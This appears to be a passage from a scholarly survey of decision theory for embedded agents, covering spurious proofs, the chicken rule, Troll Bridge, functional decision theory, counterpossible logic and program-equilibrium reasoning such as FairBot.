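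The twin Prisoner's Dilemma has the same feature. Suppose Ann and her twin are programs that normally cooperate, but each defects at random 1% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, Ann finds that cooperating earns her an average of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and defecting earns 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98. Both programs learn to defect, and their average payoff falls from about 2 to about 1. A causalist can say that the experiment worked, because randomising measures the effects of Ann's act, and her act doesn't influence her twin. So exploration remedies spurious proofs only if we already accept CDT's way of supposing.

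Agents that rely on proofs can instead use the "chicken rule", which is the standard solution according to a comment on the post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. If such an agent ever proves which action it will take, it immediately takes a different one. This blocks step 2 of the spurious proof. Even if P has a proof, it no longer follows that the agent outputs 5, because the agent might first have proved that it would output 5 and therefore output 10. To rule this out, the system would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

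The same comment says that a problem called Troll Bridge defeats the rule. Suppose crossing a bridge safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth -10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system is inconsistent. Now suppose there is a proof that the bridge blows up if the agent crosses. The agent would then cross only if its system were inconsistent, for example because it had also proved that it wouldn't cross. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. The agent therefore stays put, although the bridge is safe as long as the agent's system is consistent.

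Soares and Fallenstein describe an idealised agent that avoids spurious proofs without a separate chicken rule. The agent can tell whether any given sentence has a proof. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first option that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. Suppose the agent chose an option because it could prove that it would not, which made "if I choose this, I get the best outcome" automatically true. Its proof system would then have proved something false, which a sound system never does.

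But this method can fail when we use it to evaluate other programs. Consider a program that always outputs "Low", although "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. It provably never outputs "Medium", so we can prove that if it outputs "Medium", it gets 3. The method may therefore identify "Medium" as its best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. On Schwarz's account, neither the program nor the rock seems to have any options, because no change in its beliefs or desires would change its output.

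### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares build functional decision theory (FDT) on the impossible supposition. Under FDT, an agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. If we imagine that the sum had a different answer, we should imagine a different number on both screens. But if both calculators happen to be pink, imagining that one was green gives us no reason to imagine a change in the other. They call the connection between the two screens subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares (2020) rely on the same notion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

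FDT adds a variable to the causal model for the output of the agent's procedure, with arrows to everything that runs or represents that procedure. FDT intervenes on this variable, whereas CDT intervenes on the act. The value of an option a is then E(V | do(Output = a)), the utility the agent expects if she sets the output to a.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice using a model of her procedure. If she sets the procedure's output to "one box", she takes one box and the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it, so her credence that the million is there is 0.99, compared with 0.01 if she sets the output to "both". FDT therefore recommends taking one box, as does EDT, which uses the same weights.

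But the two theories give different recommendations in Fisher's smoking problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the common cause is a lesion that makes people love smoking. The lesion doesn't depend on the output of the agent's procedure, so her credence that she will get cancer is the same whichever output she supposes. FDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does.

*When to take one box, when to take two* asks where between these two problems the recommendations should change. It considers a lesion that affects the agent's decision rule instead of her desires. The paper argues that FDT should still recommend smoking, because what anyone else with the same procedure decides makes no difference to her. But a predictor could be very accurate just by checking for this kind of lesion. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, since the predictor does not represent her procedure.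 In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

FDT's advice therefore depends on which parts of the world count as running the agent's procedure. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that we can easily identify these parts from a physical description. A copy might be written in another programming language, and an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time, and the opposite otherwise, isn't a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct graph of these connections, and say that discovering the graph is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

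Supposing that the output changes wherever the procedure runs can also lead to strange advice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who is sure that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to not existing, so FDT recommends having children, even though he already exists and his choice can't change that.

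### Supposing a contradiction

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible. On Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, all counterpossibles are true. So if an agent's procedure in fact outputs "one box", it is true that the opaque box would have been empty had the procedure output "both", and also true that the box would have held a million dollars. Stalnaker's formula would give each outcome a weight of 1, so the weights would not add up to 1 and the agent could not use them to compare her options.

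Some logicians therefore allow false counterpossibles. In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) want it to be false that if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured, but true that if he had squared it, we would have been surprised. They also separate two kinds of impossibility. Gold couldn't have had atomic number 50, but we still reason in the usual way when we suppose that it did, so they place this supposition in worlds that obey classical logic. They place outright contradictions in "anti-logical" worlds, where A can be true while "A or B" is false.

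If we suppose that a program outputs something other than what it actually outputs, but keep its code and the laws of arithmetic fixed, we get a contradiction. The relevant worlds are then anti-logical ones, which have almost no structure to reason with. Huang and Wen's logic allows "the box would be empty" to be true and "the box would be full" to be false, but whether they are depends on a function that selects the relevant worlds, and the logic puts few restrictions on that function.

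Schwarz has further doubts about using counterpossibles in decision theory. When mathematicians suppose something impossible in order to refute it, they accept whatever they can derive from it, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions work like that, every outcome follows from every option that the agent doesn't take. Her credences may also stop being probabilities. If she remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing that her procedure outputs "both", she is certain of premises that entail that it doesn't. It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem should hold her outputs for similar problems fixed or suppose that they differ too. If they differ too, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

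In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024), who favours CDT, thinks that these difficulties rarely arise and that we can solve them when they do. He first argues that "the agent's procedure" is ambiguous in the same way as "the number of planets". The number of planets could have been odd, because there might have been nine, even though eight itself couldn't have been odd. Similarly, if the agent runs a function f that outputs "one box", f couldn't have output "both", but she might have run a different function that does. If she isn't sure which function she runs, she can suppose that her procedure outputs "both" by considering worlds where she runs such a function. This involves no contradiction, and Kocurek thinks that FDT would still give its usual advice. Schwarz had likewise suggested supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this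 problem".

Counterpossibles are needed only if the agent is certain that she runs f and would remain certain of it even supposing the output was different. Few people are in this position, though Kocurek mentions someone who has had years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and a decision theorist who is completely convinced of one theory. A program that can read its own source code is a more likely case, and FDT was developed with artificial agents in mind.

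For such agents, Kocurek answers the worry about probabilities by distinguishing the agent's language from the theorist's. When the agent supposes "A and not A", her word "not" may have an unusual meaning there. The theorist uses "not" in the ordinary way when stating the laws of probability, and the agent's credences can still obey those laws. On this view, supposing something impossible means reinterpreting some of the words that describe it. To evaluate a counterpossible, we look for reasonable interpretations that make its "if" part true and check whether the rest is true under them too.

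Kocurek admits that this isn't a complete theory, because what counts as reasonable depends on the context. It therefore doesn't settle the main disagreement about Newcomb's problem. An agent will take one box if it reinterprets "f outputs 'both'" in a way that changes every calculation of f, including the predictor's, but will take both if the reinterpretation changes only its own calculation. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn which suppositions bring them the most utility in typical situations. But what they learned would then depend on the situations they were trained in, as it did when Ann and her twin experimented.

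### Doing without correct counterfactuals

There may be no fact about what would happen if a program produced a different output. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* argues that nobody has given a good account of this, and that in a sense nobody could, because any reasoning about an incoherent world will reach a contradiction if it goes far enough. One of its alternatives, counterfactual nonrealism, says that an agent has several options only in the sense that it is uncertain what it will do and believes that it controls its action. The agent can then use the material conditional (the logician's "if") to work out what must follow if it takes each option, and choose the one with the best guaranteed result. But this brings back spurious proofs, and with them the chicken rule and Troll Bridge.

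For some purposes, proofs about what will actually happen are enough. *Math for AI safety* describes programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. A simple one cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a program that differs only in its formatting. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let P be "both cooperate". If there is a proof of P, each can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of P, so both cooperate. The same kind of reasoning led the five-and-ten agent to lose $5, but here it leads to cooperation, and neither program has to consider what would happen if its output were different. However, the designer has already fixed the rule for responding to a proof, and a general theory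 of choice would have to explain why that rule is a good one.

The post's other alternative is to let the source code vary with the choice. When an agent considers an option that its code doesn't output, it supposes that it has different code. This is close to Kocurek's first proposal, and it prevents the spurious proof. The agent may prove that its present code outputs 5, but it can't infer that taking the $10 would pay nothing, because if it took the $10 it would have different code.

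In the comments, a critic asks what else would be different in that case. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid $10. The most plausible worlds where its code makes it go right anyway might be very unlike ours, and going right might pay $100 there. The agent would then go right for a reason unrelated to its actual situation. The post's defender replies that it is even stranger to suppose a program designed to find the best option fails to find it, but concedes that the proposal isn't yet a worked-out theory. The critic's objection resembles the one against Dorr's counterfactuals, because if the background can vary with an agent's choice, so can something the agent is betting on.

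Demski and Garrabrant consider that there may be no correct counterfactuals, but don't think this would remove the puzzle. We can easily say what the five-and-ten agent should do because we look at the problem from outside, where we can replace one agent with another, but the agent can't view itself that way. People still manage to take the $10. Someone who knows she will take it might think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that taking the $5 would get her less money.

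In some recent work, artificial agents predict their own actions along with everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that initially give more credence to simpler hypotheses about the whole universe, including themselves. A universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so these agents expect others to resemble them. They therefore treat their own choices as evidence about what others will do and, reasoning as EDT recommends, cooperate with an exact copy. Such an agent can condition on any action it hasn't ruled out, but if it becomes certain what it will do, conditioning on any other action is undefined again.

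*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a similar agent, which uses the same rules to explain its actions and its observations. The paper reports some positive results but finds it hard to guarantee that the agent will learn to predict its own actions well. Because the agent chooses its actions instead of drawing them at random from its beliefs, the analysis assumes the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.
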